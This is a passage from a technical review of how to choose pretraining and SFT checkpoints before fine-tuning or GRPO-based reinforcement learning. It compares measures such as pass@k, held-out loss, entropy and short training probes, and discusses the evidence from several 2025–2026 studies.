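Pretraining can still be a useful guide despite these reversals. *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026) finds that pretraining compute predicts a model's potential after post-training more steadily than its base accuracy does. One reason may be that a base model can fail a test because it doesn't follow the answer format. SFT corrects this, while pretraining compute doesn't depend on how the questions are worded.

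Training compute works less well for choosing between checkpoints of one run. Selecting by compute always means taking the latest checkpoint, which was the wrong choice for OLMo-1B at 3 trillion tokens. Compute also can't be used to rank models of the same size trained on the same amount of data, such as those that differed only in weight decay. A developer can use it to decide which size of model to start from, and to notice when a model is doing worse than others trained with the same amount of compute.

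Direct tests of base models can also predict the order after SFT. *Before They Can Solve* compared three base checkpoints using three measurements: how well they predicted the decisive actions in recorded coding sessions, how often they chose the right code patch in a multiple-choice test, and how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded when they continued from part of a session. The prediction error is in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. The researchers then gave all three the same SFT and scored them on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified:

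| Base checkpoint | Prediction error on decisive actions | Correct patches | pass@32 from part of a session | Score after the same SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 33.4% | 13.1% | 28.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 34.4% | 34.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 36.2% | 46.9% | 61.2% |

All three measurements predicted the right order, and the published scores of models that had received different post-training show the same order. But a random guess would order three checkpoints correctly one time in six, and these checkpoints differ by more than 30 points after SFT. The multiple-choice scores span less than three points, so that test might not separate close candidates.

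*The Magic Correlations* found that how well rankings from pretraining persist after SFT varies greatly by type of ability, benchmark and model size. An average score can therefore mix benchmarks that predict the results of SFT with others that don't. A developer with records from earlier models can check which benchmarks kept their rankings and give those more weight.

### What to measure before fine-tuning

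The loss on text that resembles the planned SFT data is a good first measurement. It uses every token, so it is less noisy than counting right answers. Per-token loss can mislead when models tokenize text differently, because a model with longer tokens has more to predict in each one. For example, a model with a loss of 2.2 nats per token and 4.6 bytes per token looks worse than one with 2.0 nats and 4 bytes, but its loss per byte is lower, at 0.69 bits compared with 0.72.

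Even a fair comparison of loss leaves out a lot. OpenAI has proposed the logarithm of perplexity, which is the pretraining loss, as a shared measure of progress among AI companies. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that it covers only pretraining. He points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable after post-training. Because the two models had very different post-training, the example is more relevant to comparing finished models than to choosing a checkpoint for one fixed SFT run.

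Benchmark scores come closer to what most developers want, but they depend on how the tester presents the questions. *No Second Run* found that the best way of testing a base model can change during pretraining, for example on the coding benchmark HumanEval, so it used each checkpoint's highest score across several ways of testing. This keeps one bad prompt from lowering a checkpoint's score, but it also favours scores that are high by chance. If two ways of testing are equally good and each has independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher score overstates the checkpoint's ability by about 0.6 points on average.

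Testing neighbouring checkpoints also helps. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studied whether training on an artificial language first would help models with grammar. For one 500-million-parameter model, the benefit was 2.93 points at step 10,000, but the average over six checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 10,000 was −0.28. Only two of the six favoured the artificial language. A developer should not expect much after SFT from a lead that appears at one checkpoint but not at its neighbours.

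A developer can test whether a checkpoint is fragile by adding noise to its weights and recording how much is needed to raise the loss by a fixed amount. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) did this for 72 language models with 30 million to 600 million parameters. Tolerance to noise had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the margin-to-spread ratio, which measures how securely a model prefers the correct tokens. The correlation was higher among models trained with the same optimiser, at 0.87 to 0.89 for AdamW and 0.92 to 0.93 for Muon. The ratio is therefore safer for comparing checkpoints from similar runs. Tolerance to random noise is only a proxy for tolerance to SFT, because SFT updates are not random.

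A small change to a sensitive checkpoint can also greatly alter its later training but leave the resulting model almost equally good. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) made tiny changes to a model's weights at different points in pretraining and continued training for 200 steps. After a change at step 2,000, the updates over those 200 steps differed from those of the unchanged run by 96% of their size. After the same change at step 4,000, they differed by only 3.9%. Similar changes to the optimiser's stored averages gave the same pattern, so the weights alone don't determine this kind of sensitivity. Yet these small optimiser changes altered the loss on new text by less than 0.06.

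The most direct check is a small SFT run on each candidate, which can change their ranking, but SFT results are also noisy. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, across 75 SFT runs, the best and worst saved checkpoints within a run typically differed by 3.5 points of accuracy, which is larger than the decline on AlpacaEval in the overtraining experiment. If a developer keeps a checkpoint that scored well by chance from one run and an ordinary one from another, the difference between them may not reflect a difference between the base models. Developers can more easily see which base checkpoint is better if they decide in advance to compare the final checkpoint of every run and repeat each run with different random seeds.

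## Choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning

Developers choosing among several SFT checkpoints for RL usually take the one with the highest score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies often have separate SFT and RL teams, so the SFT team has an incentive to hand over its best-scoring checkpoint. This works only if the best model before RL is still the best afterwards. RL trains a model on differences between its own attempts at the same problem, and an average score doesn't show those differences.

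### How group-based RL learns

All the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. Some older methods train a second network to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, for example eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward r, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
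3. The program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than its group:

   A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

4. An update makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model then writes the next groups.

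Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the group provides no information about which attempts to reinforce.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, give the full quantity that the update tries to increase. Each token contributes

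min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clip function stops the update from pushing a token further once its probability has moved by more than a fraction ε in the intended direction. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. This penalty can still change the weights when every advantage is zero, but it only pulls the model back towards the reference.

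### Two models with the same score

Take two invented models. Model A always solves 25% of the problems and never solves the rest. Model B has a 25% chance of solving every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of N attempts contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 25% | 25% |
| pass@8 | 25% | 90% |
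| Groups of eight with both right and wrong attempts | 0% | 90% |

RL would never improve A, while nine in ten groups would give B a useful comparison. If RL eventually made B reliable on every problem it can sometimes solve, B's pass@1 would rise to 100%, while A's would stay at 25%. A developer releasing one of them today might still prefer A, because its successes are repeatable.

Pass@8 and the share of mixed groups agree here only because B almost never gets all eight attempts right. A model that always solves every problem has a pass@8 of 100% and no mixed groups. With eight attempts per problem, 99% of groups are mixed if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, but only 8% are mixed if that chance is 1% or 99%. A strong checkpoint can therefore get little from RL because the training problems are too easy for it. The developer can fix this by choosing harder problems instead of a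 different checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues note that a model's initial capabilities affect which data and settings suit it.

Guessing can also make pass@k misleading. A model that knows nothing and picks at random among four options gets exactly the same results as B. Pass@k is more informative when the answer is a number or a working program that the model is unlikely to guess.

### SFT scores and results after RL

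Kang and colleagues tested whether high SFT scores lead to good results after RL. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. They started from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, and varied the number of SFT examples, how often training repeated them, and which examples it used. For each SFT recipe, they ran RL on mathematics problems at least four times, with each run taking up to five days, and recorded the best average score on seven mathematics tests. This score shows what a checkpoint can achieve, but not how often a run from it goes badly.

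In one set of Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variance in the score after RL. Repeating SFT examples contributed to this mismatch. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for four epochs, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. With Qwen3, more epochs of SFT made the model worse after RL, even though SFT had raised its score well above the base model's. However, for the same amount of SFT compute, two passes over half the examples usually gave better results than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

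Developers could make the same mistake when choosing training examples. Mistral learned faster when trained on the shortest worked solutions than on a random selection, but it did much worse after RL. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily without gaining much reasoning ability.

The researchers then looked for better predictors among measurements that need no RL. One was held-out loss, the loss on SFT examples kept out of training. It eventually rises when a model trains repeatedly on the same examples, even while the model's test score keeps improving. Models with a higher held-out loss gained less from RL.

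The other was pass@64. Kang and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem for this measurement, with the formula

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number of correct attempts, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is averaged over the problems. If one attempt in 256 is correct, pass@64 is 25%, because a random quarter of the attempts has a one-in-four chance of including the correct one. Rare correct solutions can therefore raise pass@64 substantially while barely affecting pass@1.

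The table below gives the rank correlation between the results predicted from each measurement and the actual results after RL. A value of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right.

| Models compared | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, different amounts and repetitions of SFT data | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, different amounts and repetitions of SFT data | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
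| Llama, different selections of SFT examples | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Mistral, different selections of SFT examples | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is not comparable between models trained on different selections of examples, because it depends partly on how closely the held-out examples resemble each model's training examples.

These results are good evidence that pass@1 alone is not sufficient for this forecast. If it were, and a higher pass@1 always meant a better expected result, no other measurement could consistently rank the models more accurately.

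Predicting scores was harder than ranking the models. The researchers fitted a straight line to half of the models and tested it on the other half, over 100 random splits. For Llama models trained with different amounts and repetitions of SFT data, R² was 0.57 with pass@1, 0.88 with held-out loss and 0.87 with pass@64. For the corresponding Mistral models, R² was 0.79 with held-out loss, 0.50 higher than with pass@1, but only 0.57 with pass@64. The Mistral results also varied greatly between splits. A developer who needs scores rather than just a ranking would also have to run RL on some models to fit the line.

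Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of these comparisons for both predictors because its checkpoints performed so similarly after RL that there was little to predict. The experiments also covered only mathematics.

### Checkpoints with too much SFT

Too much pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune, and too much SFT can make it harder to improve with RL. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on worked mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 epochs. The two checkpoints had almost the same pass@1 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with 15.2% after 2 epochs and 15.8% after 32. But with several attempts per problem, the success rate was 30.5% for the 2-epoch checkpoint and 27.0% for the 32-epoch checkpoint.

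The over-trained checkpoint was also much more certain about each token. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 if two tokens have half each. The average was 0.184 after 2 epochs and 0.024 after 32. A model this certain tends to write nearly the same solution every time, which makes mixed groups less common.

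Liu and colleagues also repaired the over-trained checkpoint without any further SFT. They averaged its weights with those of the base model, then identified the neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions and reset them to their base values. For comparison, they included a checkpoint from DFT, a form of SFT that adjusts the loss to limit overconfidence. All four then went through the same RL, with these average scores over eight tests:

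| Starting checkpoint | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trained | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| Moderately trained | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| DFT | 8.5 | 15.2 | 6.7 |
| Over-trained, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The checkpoints with the highest and lowest scores before RL swapped places in the ranking after it. The rank correlation between scores before and after RL is −0.8, although four checkpoints are too few to estimate it well.

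The repaired checkpoint probably learned less than its large gain suggests. Before RL it scored 2.6% on ARC-Challenge, where random guessing among the four options scores about 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. RL may just have taught it the right format. Its final lead over the moderately trained checkpoint is also small, and it scored lower on the five mathematics tests, at 19.7% compared with 20.0%.

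The team trained Qwen3-8B to act as a customer-service agent. After RL, the over-trained version completed fewer retail tasks than the moderately trained one (70.3% compared with 78.3%) but more airline tasks (19.9% compared with 16.1%).

Liu and colleagues think there is still no reliable criterion for RL readiness, and they don't propose one, so developers have to start RL from several SFT checkpoints and compare the results. Their experiments suggest some warning signs: a training loss close to zero, very low entropy, little improvement from more attempts, and unusually large changes to some weights. But 32 epochs is an extreme amount of SFT, and there is no reason to treat an entropy of 0.024 as a threshold for other models.

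Gradient size would have been a misleading guide for choosing a checkpoint. During RL, the over-trained checkpoint had much larger gradients than the moderately trained one, yet its weights moved less and its reward improved less. Optimization readiness might be a better guide because it also depends on the gradient's consistency.

### Equal accuracy and similar entropy

Very low entropy may be a useful warning sign, but Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* that entropy doesn't explain why some checkpoints respond better than others. RLVR is RL with rewards that a program can verify, as in the experiments above. In OPD, or on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own attempts and a teacher model gives feedback on every token.

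The researchers prepared checkpoints of Qwen3-4B-Base in two ways, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher in both. For SFT, the student imitated correct solutions written by the teacher. For OPD, the student wrote its own solutions and learned from the teacher's feedback. Both sets then went through the same GRPO training on mathematics problems. Their accuracy was similar before this training, with the SFT checkpoints slightly ahead on average.

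After 260 steps of RL, the SFT checkpoints had reached 33.4% to 36.8%, and the OPD checkpoints 38.5% to 43.1%. Runs from the SFT checkpoints had stalled by step 100, while those from the OPD checkpoints were still improving at the end. A developer who chose only by accuracy before RL would have been slightly more likely to take an SFT checkpoint.

Entropy would not have identified the better group either. The two groups' entropies overlapped, and some SFT checkpoints started with higher entropy than OPD checkpoints but finished with lower accuracy. During RL, the OPD checkpoints' entropy fell as their accuracy rose, while the SFT checkpoints' entropy changed little.

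One possible explanation is that average entropy doesn't show what a model is uncertain about. Two models could each write a 100-token solution and be completely certain about 99 of the tokens. At the remaining token, one might be undecided between two synonyms and the other between two methods, only one of which works. Their average entropy would be the same, about 0.007, but the first model's attempts would all succeed or all fail, while the second's would be a mix of successes and failures, which RL can learn from. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest another reason for OPD's advantage: it trains the student on its own attempts, the same kind of text it will produce during RL.

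Success in RL doesn't mean that a checkpoint is ready for distillation. In one experiment, two students received OPD from the same teacher, one after RL and the other after a short period of SFT. The RL-trained student fell from 38.5% to 28.4%, while the other finished at about 35%.

### Where present competence still matters

Accuracy before RL was a better guide when comparing only the OPD checkpoints. The step-50 checkpoint was the most accurate before RL and also finished highest, at 43.1%. Later OPD checkpoints were less accurate before RL and finished between 38.5% and 40.8%. Accuracy may therefore help in choosing among checkpoints from one training method, even when it doesn't show which method prepares a model better.

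Competence also matters during pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL from many of its checkpoints without SFT. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

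This result has two limitations. First, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed to improve the model with some random seeds. The main results include only the runs that worked, so they are a better guide to what a successful run can achieve than to how likely a run is to succeed. Second, a base model trained for longer tends to have both a higher pass@1 and a higher pass@k, so the general trend doesn't establish that pass@k helps to distinguish checkpoints with the same pass@1. Kang and colleagues provide stronger evidence on that point.

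Direct RL was less effective on MATH, which is harder than GSM8K. A 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 1-billion-parameter one before and after RL, but did not gain more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning data to the smaller model's pretraining did produce larger gains.

Bansal and colleagues also found that a model's initial pass@k does not limit what RL can achieve. RL applied directly to base checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT, however, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. This second result fits one of Kang and colleagues' reasons for choosing pass@64, which was that GRPO may mainly turn occasional successes into regular ones. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the results differ because SFT had already given the model solutions to the same questions.

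### Signal and headroom

Asadulaev and colleagues tried to predict the gain from RL by multiplying two quantities. One is how much useful information the RL update carries. They calculate how strongly the reward depends on the model's internal activations (Σ), then subtract an amount for how far the actual update departs from that ideal signal (Λ). The other is headroom (H), which is how much reward the model could gain by making its better attempts more common:

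predicted impact = (Σ − Λ) · H

H = average over problems of [(1/α) · log E[e^(α·R)] − E[R]]

R is the reward, E is an average over the model's attempts at a problem, and α sets how much weight the best attempts get. With α = 1, headroom is 0 for Model A and 0.107 for Model B, although both have a pass@1 of 25%. Headroom is small when a model almost always fails (about 0.007 at a 1% success rate), because it has few good attempts to build on, and when it almost always succeeds (about 0.004 at 99%).

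The theory also gives a reason why more entropy isn't always better, which is that its upper limit on the error in the update signal rises with entropy. But a model that always writes the same attempt has no headroom. The best checkpoint for RL would have enough variation to produce better attempts without making the signal too unreliable.

The researchers tested the formula on 20 pretraining checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The task was to copy one of four labels from the prompt, and the reward was the model's probability for the correct label. The predicted impact had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the gain in reward after 10 to 30 updates. When the researchers put the predicted impact and the starting reward on a common scale and added them, the sum had a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward, and it forecast that reward better than either measurement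 alone. Because the two correlations concern different outcomes, they don't show that adding the starting reward improved the forecast of the gain.

This evidence is modest and comes from a simple task. The 20 checkpoints came from one run, so neighbouring ones were probably similar. The reward also changed smoothly with the model's probabilities, so the researchers could calculate Σ exactly. Most graders of mathematics or code return only right or wrong, so a developer working with one would have to find a way to approximate Σ.

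### Counting the groups that succeed

A measurement of a model's current behaviour can also predict whether an RL run will work at all. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle game in which a tool such as a key usually opens a chest but sometimes fails by chance. Occasionally the chest has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. After enough failures with the key, the best strategy is to try the hammer. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million of these games and controlled how often the training data contained a timely switch to the other tool.

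GRPO can teach the switch only if at least one attempt in a group switches and wins. Let pⱼ be the base model's probability of doing this in a single attempt at problem j. The expected number of successful groups is

Σⱼ [1 − (1 − pⱼ)ᴺ]

where the sum runs over every group in the planned RL run. Each term is simply pass@N for the new behaviour.

Over 400 runs, this number predicted whether a model would learn to switch. About one in ten runs succeeded when the expected number was 10, about half when it was 35, and about nine in ten when it was 80. The results were usually all or nothing. In one set of 210 runs, 138 models learned none of the nine rules in the test, 53 learned all nine, and 19 fell in between.

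The count explains why larger groups can be worse when the total number of attempts is fixed. Suppose that training uses 102,400 attempts, that 5% of problems require the hammer, and that the model has a 2% chance of using it successfully in each attempt at those problems. With groups of 4, there are 25,600 groups, and about 99 should contain a success. With groups of 256, there are only 400 groups, and about 20 should contain one. Both group sizes should produce the same total number of successes, but the larger size concentrates them in too few groups. In the experiment with this number of attempts, the model learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4, but in only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

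More training can therefore compensate for a rare behaviour, so a checkpoint that isn't ready for a short RL run may be ready for a longer one. When the switch appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the training data, no run learned it with the ordinary training budget. With four or eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training setup. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the threshold changed with the learning rate, optimiser and model size, although the count remained useful. They used models with 1.3 million to 85 million parameters and could calculate the probability of a successful switch exactly. A developer working with an ordinary language model would need to know which new behaviour to look for and sample enough attempts to find it.

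### What to measure beyond the score

Pass@k at a large k is worth measuring alongside a single capability score when a developer is choosing among SFT checkpoints for mathematical RL, especially if the checkpoints were trained on different examples. It has the strongest evidence of any measurement here, though most of that evidence comes from two model families in one study. It requires many attempts per problem, which takes a lot of compute when solutions are long.

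Held-out loss takes much less computation than pass@k because the model doesn't have to generate any text. It is useful when all the candidates trained on the same kind of SFT data and differ mainly in how much of it they used or how often they repeated it. Kang and colleagues recommend discarding checkpoints with both a lower score and a higher held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@k.

A developer should also check the share of mixed groups on the actual RL problems. Eight attempts at each of 200 problems total 1,600, compared with 102,400 in a standard run of the puzzle experiment. If about half the groups are mixed, the standard error from the choice of problems is 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect when most problems are too easy or too hard. The case for this check comes mainly from how GRPO works, since the experiments on full-size language models tested pass@k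 instead. To teach a particular rare behaviour, the developer should count groups in which that behaviour succeeds, because the model won't learn it from successes by familiar methods.

Average entropy is worth recording as a warning of extreme over-training, but the OPD experiment gives good reason not to rank ordinary checkpoints by it. The value-gradient score still needs to be tested on real tasks with right-or-wrong rewards. Checkpoints from different training methods may not be interchangeable even if they have equal accuracy and similar entropy, so a developer with enough resources should start RL from at least one checkpoint from each method.

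## Measuring plasticity with a short training probe

Starting a full RL run from each of several checkpoints shows which one responds best, but it takes a lot of compute. A training probe makes the same comparison on a smaller scale. The developer copies each checkpoint, runs the same tests on each copy, trains it briefly on the same data with the same settings, tests it again and discards it. The original weights don't change, so the developer can repeat the probe with other data or settings.

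The score at the end of the probe estimates the final level F, and the change in score measures plasticity. The developer should decide in advance which one matters.

### Designing the probe

The probe's data should resemble the planned training, because the choice of data can greatly change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. The data should also be equally new to all the candidates. If a later checkpoint's pretraining included the probe's examples, the checkpoint will gain less from them and seem less plastic than it is.

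Published fine-tuning experiments suggest a wide range of possible budgets. The 75 runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* lasted 249, 252 or 756 updates, while *Before They Can Solve* used 16.8 billion tokens per model. A very short probe may teach little beyond the answer format, and a very long one can hide the differences that the developer wants to measure. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), models with no pretraining came within 8% to 20% of fully pretrained models after both received the same heavy SFT on mathematics and code. If SFT can close that much of the gap, it could easily erase a small difference between two late checkpoints.

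A fixed learning rate limits the compute a probe needs. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) used a single rate for a large collection of pretraining checkpoints, with six passes over small sets of science questions on four ordinary data-centre GPUs. But this may favour some candidates, as it did with networks A and B. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried three rates for every model and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. This roughly triples the training compute, but it makes sense if the developer also plans to tune the learning rate in the real run.

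Repeating the probe with different random seeds shows how much of a difference is luck. If a checkpoint's score varies from seed to seed with standard deviation σ, and each checkpoint gets m runs, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is

σ · √(2/m)

With σ = 0.4 points, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is 0.57 points with one run each and 0.28 with four. Each checkpoint needs about five runs for a true difference of half a point to equal two standard errors. Picking the best of many single runs is especially risky, because if ten equally good checkpoints get one run each, the highest score will be about 0.6 points above the average by chance alone. A developer with a limited budget can probe every candidate once, then repeat the probe with new seeds on the best few and compare only the new results.

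### Probing 23 checkpoints of one model

*No Second Run*, the source of the tied pair at steps 66,000 and 87,000, applied a probe throughout a single pretraining run. The model, 801-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It trained on 11.8 trillion tokens over three months. The team could afford only one full run, so they needed to know during training whether the run was still making progress.

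The probe, Tiny-SFT, contains 6.33 billion tokens: about 2 billion each of mathematics, science and code, and 0.33 billion of instruction-following examples. The 13 checkpoints from the first stage of pretraining were trained on this data twice, because early checkpoints follow instructions less well. The 10 from later stages were trained on it once. A single pass works out to about 0.05% of the pretraining tokens, and all 23 training runs together to about 2%. Testing requires additional compute. For two of the tests, both based on mathematics contests, the model writes 32 answers to every problem, each up to 262,144 tokens long.

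The team checked the data on another company's model by giving the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B one pass of Tiny-SFT and comparing it with the company's official post-trained version. The Tiny-SFT version scored higher on 10 of 13 tests, which is good evidence that the data teaches useful skills. It doesn't establish that Tiny-SFT ranks checkpoints in the same order as full post-training would, because only one base model went through both. *Before They Can Solve* comes closer to testing this, because its three base models kept the same order in their officially post-trained versions.

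Tiny-SFT revealed progress that was not visible in the base scores. Between steps 123,000 and 210,000, the average base score stayed near 61, while the average after SFT rose from 65.34 to 66.83. Between steps 243,000 and 345,000, the base score fluctuated around 65, and the score after SFT rose from 70.54 to 72.93. A team that watched only the base scores might have stopped training too early or made an unnecessary change to the data.

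The checkpoints' ranking also changed after SFT. The Spearman rank correlation between the scores before and after SFT was 0.796 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.438 for the 10 later ones. Among the earlier checkpoints, the one from step 159,000 fell from first to third, while the one from step 210,000 rose from sixth to first.

### How much the training step explains

*No Second Run* reports the scores of all 23 checkpoints, so we can compare several simple ways of choosing one. In the table below, the first row of correlations comes from the paper, and the other figures were calculated from its published scores.

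| | 13 earlier checkpoints | 10 later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 63,000 to 210,000 | 225,000 to 345,000 |
| Rank correlation of base score with score after SFT | 0.796 | 0.438 |
| Rank correlation of training step with score after SFT | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| Points lost by choosing the highest base score | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Points lost by choosing the latest checkpoint | 0 | 0 |
| Average points lost by choosing at random | 2.10 | 1.35 |

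In the later group, choosing by base score was only slightly better than choosing at random. Choosing by step number, which is trivial to look up, worked far better in both groups. Once the step is known, the base score adds almost no information about the score after SFT. The partial rank correlation between the scores before and after SFT, which measures how far the two rankings still agree after controlling for training step, is −0.06 in the earlier group and 0.14 in the later one.

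The correlation of 0.796 comes largely from the contrast between early and late checkpoints. All six checkpoints from step 123,000 onwards scored higher than all seven earlier ones, both before and after SFT. Among those six, the correlation is about −0.55, so the ones with better base scores tended to score lower after SFT. Six checkpoints are too few to show that this reversal is real, but their narrow range of scores gives good reason to expect a weak relationship among them.

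For other models, the latest checkpoint may not be the best choice, as the overtraining of OLMo-1B showed. The probes on 801-30B-A3B were useful because they indicated that pretraining was still helping. The learning rate stayed constant across these 23 checkpoints, so lowering it can't explain the improvement.

Each probe used only one seed, so the noise has to be estimated indirectly. Scores after SFT typically lie about 0.3 points from a straight line fitted to the first plateau and 0.4 points from one fitted to the second. If this scatter is mostly noise, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 0.4 points on the first plateau and 0.6 on the second. The rises of 1.49 and 2.39 points are much larger than these errors, but the losses of 0.61 and 1.07 points from choosing by base score are each less than two standard errors.

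Some of the disagreement between the rankings may also come from differences between the two sets of tests. The team used 22 tests before SFT and 13 after it, and only six appear in both sets. Seven of the 22 measure common sense or everyday facts, while the 13 include contest mathematics and instruction following. Five of the 22 are versions or subsets of MMLU, so the base average gives a lot of weight to the knowledge MMLU covers. Two checkpoints could change places because the second set measures different skills, even if SFT improved both equally. Comparing the checkpoints on the six shared tests would remove this problem.

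The team also has an interest in the result, since they built the model, designed the probe and chose the tests, and they argue that the model is better than its base scores suggest. Their complete table allows independent checks, but it has no results from full post-training of the 23 checkpoints. Tiny-SFT is both the measurement and the outcome, so the experiment can't show how well the probe forecasts anything else.

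### From one result to a learning curve

A probe that ends with a single test can favour a checkpoint that starts well but improves slowly. Testing the copy at several points during the probe gives a learning curve instead, with little or no extra training. *No Second Run* calls the information in this curve learning aptitude. The team fine-tunes each model on data from one subject, tests it repeatedly and fits the line

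s(N) = b + k · log₁₀(N / N₀)

where b is again the score at N₀ and k the gain for each tenfold increase in data. The team leaves out the score before SFT, so k doesn't include the sudden jump that can occur when a base model first learns the answer format.

Solving for N gives the amount of data needed to reach a target score s*:

N* = N₀ · 10^((s* − b) / k)

Suppose the target score is 60. A model with b = 40 and k = 10 needs 10² = 100 times N₀ to reach it, while a model with b = 50 and k = 4 needs 10^2.5, or about 316 times N₀. The curves cross at about 46 times N₀. If a probe stopped at 10 times N₀, the models would score 50 and 54, and a developer relying on those scores would choose the second model, even though the first would score higher at the 100 times N₀ the developer planned to use.

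Small errors in the slope change these forecasts a lot. If the second model's slope were 3 instead of 4, it would need nearly seven times as much data, or about 2,150 times N₀. Extrapolating from a short curve also magnifies measurement error. If a developer measures a model at N₀ and 10 N₀, with independent standard errors of 1 point, the forecast for 1,000 N₀ has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

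The team compared 801-30B-A3B with Qwen3-30B-A3B in this way. On BFCL, a test of tool use, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.32 after 55 updates and Qwen3 scored 40.04. But 801-30B-A3B gained 8.62 points per tenfold increase in updates, while Qwen3 gained 3.33. From update 697 onwards, 801-30B-A3B scored higher every time both models were measured, and it finished at 48.65 compared with 46.26 after 3,485 updates. Starting each model's line at its first score would have predicted that 801-30B-A3B would overtake Qwen3 at about update 2,450. Fitting the line to all the measurements matters because a single low or high starting point can make the forecast badly wrong.

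On SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on real software projects, 801-30B-A3B was ahead throughout. It scored 26.95 after 30 updates and had a slope of 9.15, while Qwen3 had a slope of 5.03. Qwen3 scored zero on its first three measurements, up to update 120, and reached 8.76 by update 1,922. A straight line fits this curve poorly, because a model can improve for some time before it completes any task. From update 120 to the end, Qwen3 gained about 7.3 points per tenfold increase in updates, so the slope of 5.03 understates how fast it was learning once it began to succeed.

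801-30B-A3B had another advantage on this test because its pretraining data included more than 100 billion tokens of worked software tasks, many in the format of SWE-agent, the program that runs the test. This could partly explain the model's higher score and steeper slope. The team has so far used learning aptitude only to compare different models, and suggests that future work use it to choose among checkpoints of one run.

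### Preparation that looks like plasticity

Familiarity with a task can greatly affect both a model's score and its gain from a probe. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They use "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of what the tests will require, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. The term excludes training on the test questions themselves, which would be cheating.

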